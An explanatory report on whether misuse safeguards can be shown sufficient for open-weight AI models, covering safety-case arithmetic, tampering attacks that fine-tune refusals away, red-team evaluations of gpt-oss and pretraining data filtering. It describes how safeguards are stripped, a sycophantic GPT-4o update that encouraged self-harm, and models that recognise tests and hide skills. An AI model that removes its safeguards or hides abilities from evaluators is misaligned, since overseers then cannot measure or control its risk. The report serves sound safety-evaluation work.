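# Arguing that misuse safeguards are sufficient when a model's weights are public

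## What a sufficiency argument is and what publishing the weights removes from it

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, called weights, anyone can download, run and modify. Examples include Meta's Llama, DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss. Developers usually give their models, open or not, misuse safeguards, which are measures meant to stop people from using a model to cause serious harm, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into critical infrastructure. A sufficiency argument is an evidence-based argument that the safeguards keep misuse risk below a stated level. Researchers have worked out in some detail how to make such an argument for a model that stays on its developer's servers. Much of that argument depends on the developer's continuing control over who uses the model and how, which the developer gives up by publishing the weights.

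### Weights, fine-tuning and refusals

A language model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a program that combines them with input text to predict the next word. A developer sets the weights by training, in which software repeatedly adjusts them so that the model gets a little better at predicting a vast body of text. The model gets most of its knowledge from the first long training run, called pretraining. Developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts.

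Fine-tuning is the same procedure on a small scale. Someone trains a finished model further on a modest set of examples, which changes its behavior somewhat. Refusal training is fine-tuning that adjusts the weights until the model declines harmful requests. It usually leaves the hazardous knowledge in place, and the same weights also encode the refusal behavior. A user who has only a chat window can try to get around that behavior with a cleverly worded prompt, known as a jailbreak, while a user who has the weights can fine-tune the model again to remove it.

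Most commercial models are hosted: the developer's computers run them, and users send text through an app or a programming interface (an API). In an open-weight release, the developer posts the file of weights for download, typically on a platform such as Hugging Face. "Open-weight" is more accurate than the common label "open source", because developers usually keep the training data and training code private. Many arrangements fall in between, including hosted services that let customers fine-tune a model without giving them the weights. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) draws the line at the point where the weights become publicly available, which is the line that matters for misuse.

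### Why developers publish weights

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint document of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, sorts the benefits of publishing weights into outside scrutiny, research, wider adoption, and a broader spread of power. In practice, a hospital can run a model on its own machines without sending patient data to a third party. A small team can adapt a model to a language that no large company serves well. Competitors can enter a market without first paying for a frontier training run.

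Research benefits most directly, because some work on how models function requires the weights. Thinking Machines, the company behind the open-weight model Inkling, points out in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* that scientists know how shallow refusals are only because they could examine the internals of open models. The company also favors openness for a political reason, because without strong open models, expertise in training and deployment could end up in a few laboratories. A larger pool of testers also makes it more likely that somebody finds a flaw, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes, but does not guarantee it.

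### A sufficiency argument for a hosted model

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use and setting. A sufficiency argument is one kind of safety case. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) is the most explicit published example. It describes a hypothetical developer whose hosted assistant would, without safeguards, give real help towards a large-scale harm. The developer therefore cannot argue that the model is too weak to give such help, and has to show that the safeguards keep the risk below a threshold, T, which could be a number of expected deaths per year or a sum of financial damage.

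The argument concerns novices, meaning people with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. A novice counts as making an attempt only if they work at causing the harm for more than two weeks. The developer trains the model to refuse harmful requests and runs two classifiers, separate programs that read each request and each answer and block the harmful ones. Users must prove their identity to open an account. The developer suspends and then bans accounts that keep sending suspicious requests, and reports the worst cases to the police. It also pays for reports of new jailbreaks, and every 24 hours it retrains the model and the classifiers against the jailbreaks it has found.

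The first step is to measure how much work it takes to get past the safeguards. Experts write a set of harmful requests that represents the path to the harm. The developer then pays a red team to break the safeguards and get those requests answered. Graders score each answer from 0, no help at all, to 1, as helpful as the unprotected model would have been. The result for each red teamer is a curve of requests fulfilled against time spent. Bans would interrupt the exercise, so the developer adds time to the red teamers' recorded time instead of locking them out. A second red team determines how much to add by measuring how long it takes to get past the identity checks and regain access.

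Next, an uplift model converts effort into risk. Uplift ordinarily means the increase in a person's chance of causing a given harm that comes from having the model; Clymer and colleagues use the word for the extra expected damage summed over everyone who tries. Let *a* be the number of attempts per year and *D* the damage from a successful one. Let p(t) be the chance that an attempt succeeds after t days of work, and f(t) the distribution of how many days people are willing to put in. Then the risk is

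R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

and the uplift is R with the safeguarded assistant minus R without the assistant. (The printed formula for the no-assistant case contains the wrong success curve, evidently a slip, since the paper defines the right one a few lines earlier.) Safeguards come in as a delay. If a novice makes Q requests a day, and getting r requests past the safeguards costs E(r) days in all, then

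p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

where p_pre is the success curve with an unprotected model and p_post the curve with a protected one. Suppose, with invented figures, that a novice makes 10 requests a day and needs 300 answers. An unprotected model would supply them in 30 days. If evading the safeguards takes another 60, the novice reaches on day 90 the chance of success that the unprotected model would have given on day 30. Many people would have given up by then, and the estimated risk falls accordingly.

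The developer compares the estimate with T before launch and throughout deployment. Red teamers keep looking for holes and may buy jailbreaks on black markets, as a criminal would. If the forecast approaches T, the developer has one month to repair the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restrict access. To check whether one month is soon enough, Clymer and colleagues simulated the release of a universal jailbreak, a trick that works on any request, which removes all protection at once. With their example settings, risk took three months to cross T because novices need time to complete an attempt, so a response within one month was soon enough.

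This argument is hard to make even with full control of the model. Clymer and colleagues call their uplift model a toy with highly uncertain parameters, and say the method fits badly where a few requests are enough for serious harm or where the harm comes within days. Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind wrote in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) that red teaming can show how hard a dangerous capability is to reach, but that relating this difficulty to overall risk needs more research. An illustrative calculation for cyberattacks in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) put ordinary hosted access to the most advanced models, even with strong safeguards, above the proposed limit as of June 2026. Access for trusted customers could meet the limit, provided that independent audits confirm the identity checks, the monitoring and the security of the weights.

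### What publication removes

The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* divides safeguards into those that stop people with access from getting harmful output, those that stop dangerous people from getting access, and those that maintain the other two over time. Publishing the weights removes all of the access safeguards and nearly all of the maintenance safeguards. Of the output safeguards, only those the developer has trained into the weights are included in the published file. The table goes through the premises of the argument for a hosted model one at a time. Rate limits are not in Clymer and colleagues' list, but Tse and colleagues count them among a hosting company's ordinary controls.

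| Premise of the hosted argument | Control behind it | After publication |
|---|---|---|
| Classifiers screen every request and answer | All traffic passes through the developer's servers | Users run the weights without the classifiers |
| Identity checks keep dangerous or banned people out | The developer issues the accounts | Nobody needs an account |
| Bans and police reports make probing costly | The developer sees requests and can tie them to a person | Nobody sees the requests, and failed attempts carry no penalty |
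| Rate limits slow an attacker down | The developer meters use | Only the attacker's own hardware sets the pace |
| Patches close each new hole within a day | The developer runs the only copy | Old copies keep working, and users decide whether to update |
| Continuous testing gives early warning | The developer tests the system that people actually use | The developer can test its own copy but cannot see what others have made of theirs |
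| The developer can restrict access within a month | The developer can switch the service off | Copies stay in circulation |
| Refusal training stops direct requests | Users cannot alter the weights | Refusals last until someone trains them away |

In the safety case, Clymer and colleagues also support the claim that the safeguards will stay in place with the premise that no outsider seems likely to be motivated and capable of removing them. That is reasonable for a hosted model, provided nobody steals the weights, and Shah and colleagues treat protection against theft as a separate mitigation. For an open-weight model, the premise is false as soon as the weights are published. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable the safeguards.

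In the equation for delay, E(r) tends to grow with the number of requests to a hosted model, because bans and patches keep undoing the attacker's progress. Someone who holds the weights only has to train the refusals away once, and later requests then take no extra effort. If the training takes c days, the equation becomes p_post(t + c) = p_pre(t). The 60 days of delay in the invented example shrink to c, which may be tiny. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* reports that a few dozen training examples and a matter of minutes are enough to undo current fine-tuned safeguards.

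Novices do not even have to do this themselves. Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and well-resourced actors, and note that a capable group can strip a model's safeguards and post the result for ordinary users to download. An argument about a hosted model could consider only novices and rely on tests by a red team more skilled than they are. Once the weights are public, the argument must account for the most skilled person willing to share a stripped model. Running and fine-tuning the largest models takes expensive hardware and expertise, however, so Tse and colleagues expect the risk from frontier models to come mainly from well-resourced groups.

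A developer can still release classifiers alongside the weights, and the UK AI Security Institute considers this worthwhile against accidents and unsophisticated users. However, the developer cannot rely on these classifiers to argue that its safeguards are sufficient against determined users. Licence terms are even weaker evidence of sufficiency. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites the alleged use of Meta's models for Chinese military purposes, which the licence expressly prohibited.

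Publication is also irreversible. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the earlier version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which has more than three million downloads a month and cannot be rolled back in this way. A developer can publish a hosted model's weights at any time but can never make the model hosted-only again. Removing the weights from the main platforms deters casual users and slows the spread, and offering a safer replacement can make the model obsolete sooner, but determined users will still find copies that others have kept.

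Publishing the weights lengthens the period the argument has to cover. Clymer and colleagues need to forecast risk about a month ahead, since the developer can act within a month. A developer who publishes the weights has to forecast risk for as long as the model remains useful to an attacker, and account for modification methods that nobody has invented yet. In terms of their simulation, publication resembles a universal jailbreak on launch day with no developer response afterward. The developer therefore has to gather all the evidence before release.

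### Five claims that can survive publication

In presenting the safety case in *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, the UK AI Security Institute named two alternatives to arguing from safeguards. A developer can argue that the model lacks the capability for the harm, or that society can withstand it. Both arguments remain available when the weights are public. In current debates about open releases, developers and their critics use five claims that do not depend on control of the model, and a developer can combine them.

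A developer may claim that the model cannot do the harm even after tampering, which means changing its weights or internal workings to remove safeguards or draw out capabilities. This claim is the strongest of the five, because if it holds, nothing needs to stop the attacker. The natural way for the developer to support it is to do the malicious fine-tuning itself. Specialists make the model as dangerous as they can through training, then test it on the hard steps in causing the harm. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss and reported that the modified versions stayed below its threshold for high capability.

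The developer may instead concede that an attacker could recover the capability, but claim that doing so would take too many resources. According to Casper and colleagues, anyone can undo any safeguard with enough fine-tuning on enough data, so developers can at best make this onerous. It would count as evidence if an independent red team with a plausible attacker's budget and data tried many kinds of modification and still failed to recover the capability. Showing that an attack requires many training steps would not be enough by itself, since even thousands of steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars.

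Controls outside the model may block the harm. Someone with a recipe for a pathogen still needs genetic material, and companies that synthesise DNA can screen orders for dangerous sequences. In the uplift model, such measures lower the chance that an attempt succeeds, or the damage if it does, but don't change the effort of evading safeguards. If testers placed disguised orders with many suppliers and nearly all the suppliers caught them, that would support the claim that screening blocks the harm. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that legal controls can also work after the weights are published, but only at the right chokepoints.

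A developer can argue that a release would add little to what already exists, as Thinking Machines did for Inkling. The company trained variants that comply with harmful requests, tested them on weapons-related and hacking tasks, and found them comparable to open-weight models already available. Outside testers reached similar conclusions. Thinking Machines inferred that publication was unlikely to add material risk.

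Finally, a developer may accept that the release adds risk and claim that the benefits outweigh it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* says this may be true of models that aren't capable enough to be dangerous, depending on how much risk the decision-maker will tolerate. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released* makes the same comparison for dangerous models. It weighs faster safety research and greater public awareness of AI, which could reduce later and larger risks, against an estimated many thousands of deaths a year from models that significantly help amateurs with bioweapons. The evidence for such a claim would have to include measured benefits, such as safety findings that depended on having the weights, and some reason to think that restricted access for researchers would not have produced them.

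### Absolute risk and added risk

A claim about absolute risk compares the total harm expected along some path after the model's release with a fixed ceiling. A claim about added risk, or marginal risk, concerns the difference between the world with the release and the world without it. Suppose the ceiling for one kind of attack is 5 units of expected harm a year, a single release may add at most 1, and existing models and tools already account for 10. A new model that raises the total to 10.1 passes the test of added risk because it adds only 0.1, although the total is about twice the ceiling. If existing tools accounted for only 0.5 and the model raised the total to 3, the total would be under the ceiling, but the model would fail the test of added risk because it added 2.5.

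Inability, the difficulty of tampering and outside controls usually support a claim about absolute risk, since a developer can establish them without mentioning any other model. The claim that a release adds little is by definition about added risk, and weighing the benefits means comparing them with added risk. But a single experiment can support either kind of claim. OpenAI compared its fine-tuned gpt-oss with a danger threshold, while Thinking Machines compared its fine-tuned Inkling with other downloadable models. A high score might defeat a claim about absolute risk without weakening one about added risk, if enough other downloadable models scored as high.

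Marginal risk is measured against a baseline of existing tools, so anyone who makes a claim about added risk must state the baseline. Authors use different ones. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses the world without language models, estimated from historical frequencies and case studies. Thinking Machines uses the world with every open-weight model already published. The same release can look dangerous against the first baseline and negligible against the second.

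Clymer and colleagues word the main claim of their safety case for hosted models in two ways. In one place they say that the assistant does not *pose* risk above T, and in another that it does not *increase* risk above T. Their formula subtracts the risk in a world without this particular assistant. The ambiguity is a limited problem for a hosted model, because the developer can revisit the estimate every month and restrict access if it is too high. A developer who publishes the weights makes the subtraction only once. If every later developer then counts the published model as part of the baseline, each release can pass because it adds only a little risk, while the total risk keeps rising.

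## Testing what the weights can do after someone has modified them

A developer who claims that an open-weight model cannot cause a given harm has to say which version of the model the claim covers. Developers have usually tested the version they release, often by counting how many harmful requests it refuses. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that this practice is flawed because a determined attacker will fine-tune the model before using it. A test of the claim therefore has to use the most capable version that an outsider could plausibly make.

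### How far the shipped version understates the danger

Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, measured the difference between a model with its safeguards intact and the same model without them, which they call the safety gap. Ideally they would have used real weapons questions with expert answers, but they knew of no such benchmark, and publishing one could be dangerous. They multiplied two numbers instead:

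effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance

Accuracy is the share of questions the model answers correctly on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a multiple-choice test of nearly 4,000 mostly harmless questions on related topics in biology, chemistry and hacking. Compliance is the share of openly harmful requests that the model answers.

They applied this to Meta's Llama 3 models, from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. As shipped, the models typically complied with fewer than 5% of requests about biological weapons. After light fine-tuning, or an edit to the weights that needs no training, they complied with up to 95%. Accuracy hardly changed and ranged from about 55% for the smallest model to about 85% for the largest. At 95% compliance, those accuracies would give scores of 0.52 and 0.81. Most of the shipped models scored below 0.05 whatever their size, so a tester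 who looked only at them would have concluded that larger models were no more dangerous than smaller ones. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models showed the same pattern.

The measure is rough. A model that guesses at random scores about 25% on a test with four options, and the multiplication assumes that a model is as accurate on dangerous questions as on harmless ones. Dombrowski and colleagues also studied only two model families, neither of which had safeguards designed to resist tampering. Still, the direction is clear enough that Tse and colleagues advise developers to estimate the gap before training begins, when they can still change the model's size.

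A developer who tests a model only with prompts, leaving its weights alone, can miss the worst case. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) measured this gap in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. They took a Llama 3 model that answered 70% of the WMDP biology questions correctly and applied eight methods of unlearning, which means training a finished model to lose particular knowledge. Scores fell to between 24% and 32%, close to chance. When they tried to recover the knowledge, the best of five prompt attacks raised scores only to between 27% and 39%, while the best of six tampering attacks raised seven of the eight models to between 57% and 71%. The eighth stayed at 36%, but unlearning had left it barely fluent. Sixteen steps of fine-tuning were enough to undo leading unlearning methods.

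One of those models went from 26% to 28% under prompt attacks and to 66% under tampering, so the unlearning would have looked successful if tested with prompts alone. Che and colleagues conclude that prompt tests can give only a lower bound on a model's worst behavior. Fine-tuning attacks usually recovered more than the best prompts did, so they also gave a cautious estimate of what new jailbreaks might achieve. Tse and colleagues go further and describe simulated tampering as an upper bound. That may be roughly right for prompts, but it is wrong for tampering, because another team might make a better attempt where one has failed.

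### Choosing the attacker

Some outsiders could make a more capable version of the model than others could. The first two columns of this table give the four tiers in Tse and colleagues' framework, and the third adds what each tier implies for a test.

| Tier | What people in it can do | What the developer has to test |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary users | Run models with standard software and published jailbreaks, without changing the weights | The shipped model and any stripped version they could download |
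| Skilled developers | Fine-tune or edit a model on a single machine with public tools | Cheap removal of refusals |
| Professional teams | Retrain all the weights and build agents and other software around the model | Sustained training in the dangerous field, with tools |
| Well-resourced actors | Draw on private data, and on expertise, money and computing power comparable to a developer's | Anything the developer could do with its own model |

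A tier still describes an attacker only loosely. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* describes an attacker by six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisational capacity, operational infrastructure, money and time horizon. It recommends fixing these before testing starts, much as medical researchers register their analysis before they see the data. Otherwise, a developer can look at the test results and then choose to describe an attacker who happens to fail.

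The test should not be based on the typical user, who has little money and even less skill, because only the first person to remove the safeguards has to bear the cost. Suppose a team spends $50,000 to strip a model's safeguards and train it further, then posts the result, and 1,000 people download it. The cost works out to $50 per user and falls as the file spreads, and the downloaders don't have to pay even that. The safeguards give no protection against an amateur who can find the file, even if removing them would have cost that person $50,000.

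The developer should have its best specialists modify the model, then test what a novice could do with the result. Developers may instead limit the modification to a novice's budget, because they often define their danger thresholds in terms of novices.

Some modified models will stay private. A government laboratory that trained a specialist weapons model, for example, would have good reason to keep it. General-purpose models with their safeguards removed are more likely to circulate, because many people with no violent purpose want a model that never refuses. Dangerous versions can also spread by accident. A biology company might retrain a model heavily for legitimate research and publish the weights, which would give everyone access to the added capabilities.

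### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

The fullest published attempt at such a test is the study by Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI of gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two open-weight models the company released in August 2025. They imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good training software, the ability to collect specialist data, and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing. This attacker could not have built a model like gpt-oss from scratch, and so falls below Tse and colleagues' top tier. The team exceeded the attacker's means in one respect by using OpenAI's own best training methods.

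Those methods were forms of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and software strengthens the behavior that scores well. The team first rewarded the model for answering harmful requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model did as well as before on general science questions.

The researchers trained gpt-oss to use a web browser while answering specialist biology questions from public and in-house collections. They also gave it laboratory protocols into which another model had inserted mistakes, because gpt-oss lagged furthest behind human experts at finding such mistakes. They mainly compared it with a version of OpenAI's closed model o3 that didn't refuse requests, to approximate what an attacker might get from a hosted model through jailbreaks. They also tested the open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking as released.

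| Biology test | Expert baseline | Result for gpt-oss after malicious fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge: multiple-choice questions on the stages of making a biological threat | 80% (experts' most common answers) | One point above o3, about level with Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA: finding errors in laboratory protocols | 54% (80th-percentile expert) | Below the experts and o3, slightly above DeepSeek |
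| Gryphon Free Response: long answers on the same stages | About 20% | Above the experts, below o3, within noise of the three open-weight models |
| TroubleshootingBench: diagnosing faults in unpublished protocols | 80th percentile of 12 PhD biologists | Below the experts and o3, clearly above the other open-weight models |

SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, ran four further tests with OpenAI. On average, the fine-tuned gpt-oss matched o3 and beat DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing by about 3 to 5 points.

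For cybersecurity, the team trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, which are puzzles in which the player breaks into a system to retrieve a hidden string. The model had a terminal and a browser, and the team blocked sites that contained solutions. It kept the professional-level challenges for the final test, where training raised scores by less than the margin of error and the model stayed below o3. In five simulated networks, where an attack takes many linked steps, every model scored zero unless it received hints. Most failures reflected weak general competence, such as wasting time on slow commands or abandoning a good approach too soon. Other ways of drawing out skill added at most four percentage points.

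An attacker can also simply keep trying. Wallace and colleagues modelled the chance of at least one success in k attempts as

1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

where p is the chance of success on a single attempt and α allows for the fact that repeated attempts tend to fail for the same reasons. From their data they estimated that the model would need 367 attempts to solve 75% of the professional challenges. That many attempts may be affordable for someone who searches open-source code for flaws in private. On a live network it would probably attract attention.

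Wallace and colleagues concluded that malicious fine-tuning made gpt-oss more capable, especially in biology, but left it below o3 on average. They thought a release might add a little biological risk without substantially advancing what open models could do. In biology, a model reaches OpenAI's High threshold if it gives novices meaningful help towards creating a known biological threat. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and found that the fine-tuned model did not reach High in either field, which contributed to the decision to release.

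The comparison with o3 is solid for models of that time, but the step from "below o3" to "below High" is harder to check. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models and reviewed the method for OpenAI, noted that o3 was itself close to the threshold. o3 had beaten the experts in every biology test but one of the four, ProtocolQA, so the judgment that it was below High depended heavily on that benchmark. METR asked for clear criteria. OpenAI first answered that it made such judgments holistically. It later said that it had preregistered thresholds for biology, but it did not share them. An outsider can therefore confirm that gpt-oss scored below o3, but cannot tell how far it was from the High threshold.

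METR's review was also limited because its recommendations had to be feasible within 14 business days and a nondisclosure agreement gave OpenAI approval over the published account. METR made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI counted nine as adopted. METR considered five of its six most urgent recommendations implemented and the sixth, which concerned the criteria, only partly implemented.

Wallace and colleagues acknowledge several limits to their tests. They did not restore the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered from the original training data, and they did not build elaborate software around the model, although earlier work had shown that systems that split a task among several agents can do better. Their cyber training data contained no previously unknown flaws in real software. They did not maliciously fine-tune the rival open models, which makes those models look weaker than they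 are. Most of the tests were harmless stand-ins for steps toward an attack, and none measured whether the model helps a person get further in a laboratory. METR adds that a biology start-up that retrained gpt-oss and published the result would have fallen outside the threat model.

### Later models and later practice

The scores describe models from the summer of 2025, and the cyber results in particular are out of date. In October 2026 Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page reported that GLM 5.3, an open-weight model from Z.AI, had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for roughly $1,000. The fixes were public, but users had not yet received them, so the attacks would have worked on real machines. The attacks covered six releases of the browser, and each needed only one click from the victim. This task differs from OpenAI's simulated networks, so the two results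 are not directly comparable. Even so, the zeros from 2025 are no longer evidence of what open-weight models can do in cybersecurity.

Testing practice has moved more slowly. Casper and colleagues found no tampering tests in the technical reports for most frontier open-weight models, and gpt-oss was the only one they knew of whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning before release. Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* that developers still rely on evaluations designed for closed models, which miss the risks peculiar to open weights. They propose four approaches, together called proportional evaluation, to fit testing to those risks. Of the 37 model families they reviewed, all released between the start of 2025 and April 2026, one met all four and most met none.

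A lack of tools is becoming a weaker excuse for not running these tests. Dombrowski and colleagues published their toolkit, and *TamperBench* (2026) collects tampering attacks, defences and scoring methods. It also covers accidental damage from harmless fine-tuning. A common suite lets readers compare developers' results, which is nearly impossible when each team invents its own attack. It also sets a minimum standard for testing, because a developer that has not tried the published attacks can hardly claim to have looked for the worst case.

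### From one team's failure to a margin of safety

Suppose a capable team has done all this and its best modified version still falls short of the threshold. Let S be the highest score the team reached, S* the highest score that any relevant attacker could reach while the model is still worth using, and T the threshold. The team has observed that S < T, but the developer's claim is that S* < T. To get from one to the other, the developer needs

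S + m < T

where the margin m is at least as large as S* − S.

David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. He is right if "show" means "prove", since nobody can try every modification. A developer can decide to release a model without proof that it is safe, but then has to justify the size of m.

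When a testing team has a smaller budget than an attacker, the best evidence of what the attacker could achieve is the trend in the team's own results. Suppose a test has a threshold of 60 points and the team's best score is 48. If the last doubling of effort added 3 points, and the attacker could put in four times the team's effort, two more doublings at the same rate would raise the score to 54. A score that had stopped rising would justify a smaller margin. In OpenAI's cyber tests, several extra methods added little, so more of the same would probably not have helped. More data might still help. Wallace and colleagues call their training sets small and incomplete, and a state programme may hold laboratory records that no AI company has. A developer can estimate the effect of more data by training on half of its own and seeing how much the score drops.

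More attempts reduce the uncertainty only if they differ. Che and colleagues found that three underlying factors explained 89% of the variation in how well their 11 attacks worked, and that attacks of the same type tended to succeed or fail together. Ten failures with variants of one method therefore provide little more evidence than one failure. An outside team with full access to the weights and its own ideas can provide more evidence than further variants would.

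Published weights stay the same, but training methods, supporting software and data keep improving, so later attackers may get more out of the model. Casper and colleagues note that a small amount of fine-tuning, together with techniques that let a model reason for longer, has lifted models well above their advertised abilities. To estimate how much margin to allow for this, a developer could take an open model from two years ago and compare what testers got out of it then with what current methods get out of it now. If the difference were 5 points, the invented example would have used 11 of its 12 points. Measurement error in some of OpenAI's tests was several points, more than the one point remaining, so the claim would fail even though the team never came close to the threshold. The margin has to last until attackers have moved on to better models. Tse and colleagues advise new tests whenever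 the training, the tools or the form of release changes materially, but after publication these tests can only warn of a problem, not stop the release.

**Models that recognise tests.** A model that can tell a test from real use might score below its true ability. Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, looked for internal signs that models can make this distinction and found that the ability changes predictably with model size. Adding a fixed number of points to the score is a poor remedy, because a model that hides a skill could hide all of it. Malicious fine-tuning helps somewhat, since it rewards the model for doing its best, but the developer should check that it works. Researchers have built "password-locked" models, which show a skill only when the prompt contains a secret phrase. If the team can recover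 a skill that colleagues have hidden this way, its failure to find a dangerous skill is stronger evidence that the model lacks one. If it recovers only 80% of the hidden skill, the shortfall gives a first estimate of the margin to add to the real test score. If it recovers nothing, a low score on the real test is almost no evidence that the model lacks the dangerous skill.

Benchmarks can be poor proxies for harm. A model can pass a multiple-choice biology test and be of little use in a lab, or fail it and still help with a step the test omits. Wallace and colleagues treat a poor score as strong evidence that a model lacks a skill the attack requires, although a good score does not prove that the model is dangerous. That reasoning works only if the skill is indispensable and the attacker cannot get it elsewhere, for instance by hiring someone. The model should also fall clearly short on several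 separate steps, so that the conclusion does not depend on one badly designed benchmark. According to METR's review, an earlier version of ProtocolQA overstated performance, and OpenAI had to correct it and rerun every model. A trial comparing people with and without the modified model would measure uplift more directly, but it would cost more and take longer.

All these margins require a gap between the model's score and the threshold, and that gap shrinks as models become more capable. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* reports that in February 2026 Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model, would help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic expected that clearly ruling out the next level of capability might soon be difficult or impossible. The *International AI Safety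 Report 2026* finds that open-weight models trail the leading closed ones by less than a year, so their developers face the same difficulty soon after. Tse and colleagues advise setting a lower danger threshold for open-weight models than for hosted ones, so developers of open-weight models would also need to stop sooner.

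## Removing hazardous material from the training data

The margin between a model's worst-case score and the danger threshold need not shrink if the developer can hold down the dangerous ability while the model's other abilities improve. One way to try this is pretraining data filtering, in which the developer searches the collected text for material that teaches the hazardous subject and deletes it before the main training run. If the filter works, the weights never contain the knowledge, so an attacker who trains away the refusals gets a model that complies with hazardous requests but lacks the knowledge to help with them.

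### Why missing knowledge is harder to restore

Refusal is a single behavior that applies across many topics, so a little fine-tuning can remove it for all of them while leaving the model's knowledge intact. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) quotes earlier research that describes the usual effect of fine-tuning as a "wrapper" around abilities that hardly change.

If facts are filtered out of a model's training data, an attacker has to restore them one subject at a time. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, found evidence of this in models that learn to predict the building blocks of proteins much as chatbots learn to predict words. When they left some families of viruses out of the training data, a model with 650 million parameters got worse at those families and changed little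 on the others. An attacker who wants the missing knowledge therefore needs text that contains it. Somebody has to find and prepare that specialist text, whereas anyone can download a generic dataset for removing refusals.

### The *Deep Ignorance* experiment

O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch on 550 billion tokens (the words and word fragments that a model processes). The final stage of training, which covered the last 50 billion tokens, used a higher share of instructive and specialist text. One model was trained on all the data, and the others on filtered versions of it.

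The filter had two stages. The first looked for terms typical of hazardous biology, which a language model had extracted from 24,453 documents on such topics. According to the summary on EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* page, the list had about 6,000 terms and the corpus had more than 400 million documents. Any document with fewer than two listed terms passed, and about nine in ten did. A small classifier, trained on 198,184 labelled examples, could then decide which of the rest to delete. The whole process took a day and a half on 80 processors, and the classifier used less than 1% of the computation needed to train the main model.

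O'Brien and colleagues preferred deleting harmless documents to missing hazardous ones. The strong version of their filter skipped the classifier and deleted every document that the word list flagged, which was 8.42% of the main corpus and 9.36% of the final-stage text. The weak version used the classifier only in the final stage, where it cut deletions to 4.96%.

The researchers used the biology questions from WMDP as a proxy for hazardous knowledge. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on that test, far above chance, so they discarded questions that other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. In a second, harder version with 1,076 questions, models had to rate each answer without seeing the alternatives, and the filtered models scored no better than chance. On the multiple-choice version, the filtered models scored lower than the unfiltered model but higher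 than models with circuit breaking, a defence added after training that scrambles a model's internal activity on hazardous topics. Filtering did not noticeably lower scores on tests of common sense, reading comprehension, school and college biology, or 53 other academic subjects.

The attacks showed larger differences between the two defences.

| Attack | Filtered models | Models with circuit breaking |
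|---|---|---|
| Sixteen solved questions in the prompt | Some protection | Better protection |
| Automatically optimised prompts | Better protection on average | Weaker protection |
| Direct changes to internal activity | Failed on multiple choice, held on the harder version | Better on multiple choice, worse on the harder version |
| Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text | No change | Protection quickly failed |
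| Fine-tuning on hazardous-biology text | Resisted for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens | Gave way more than ten times sooner |
| A passage containing the answer | Answered well | Resisted |
| Fine-tuning plus such a passage | Failed | Failed |

The Wikipedia result is the best evidence that circuit breaking leaves knowledge in a model's weights. The articles were general text with no focus on biology, so whatever the circuit-broken models recovered must already have been there. Combining filtering with circuit breaking protected better than either alone against attacks that used solved examples or changed the model's internal activity. Training the filtered models on invented documents that taught false biology did not help and often raised their scores.

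The resistance is large compared with earlier defences but small in absolute terms. All the fine-tuning attacks together took about 17 hours on two processors, and Maiwald and colleagues put the cost of a single run at about $50. Computing power is therefore no obstacle to an attacker, even though the papers disagree about how much fine-tuning is needed. Maiwald and colleagues say that recovering the lost performance takes 305 million tokens, whereas O'Brien and colleagues report that the models resisted an attack of that length.

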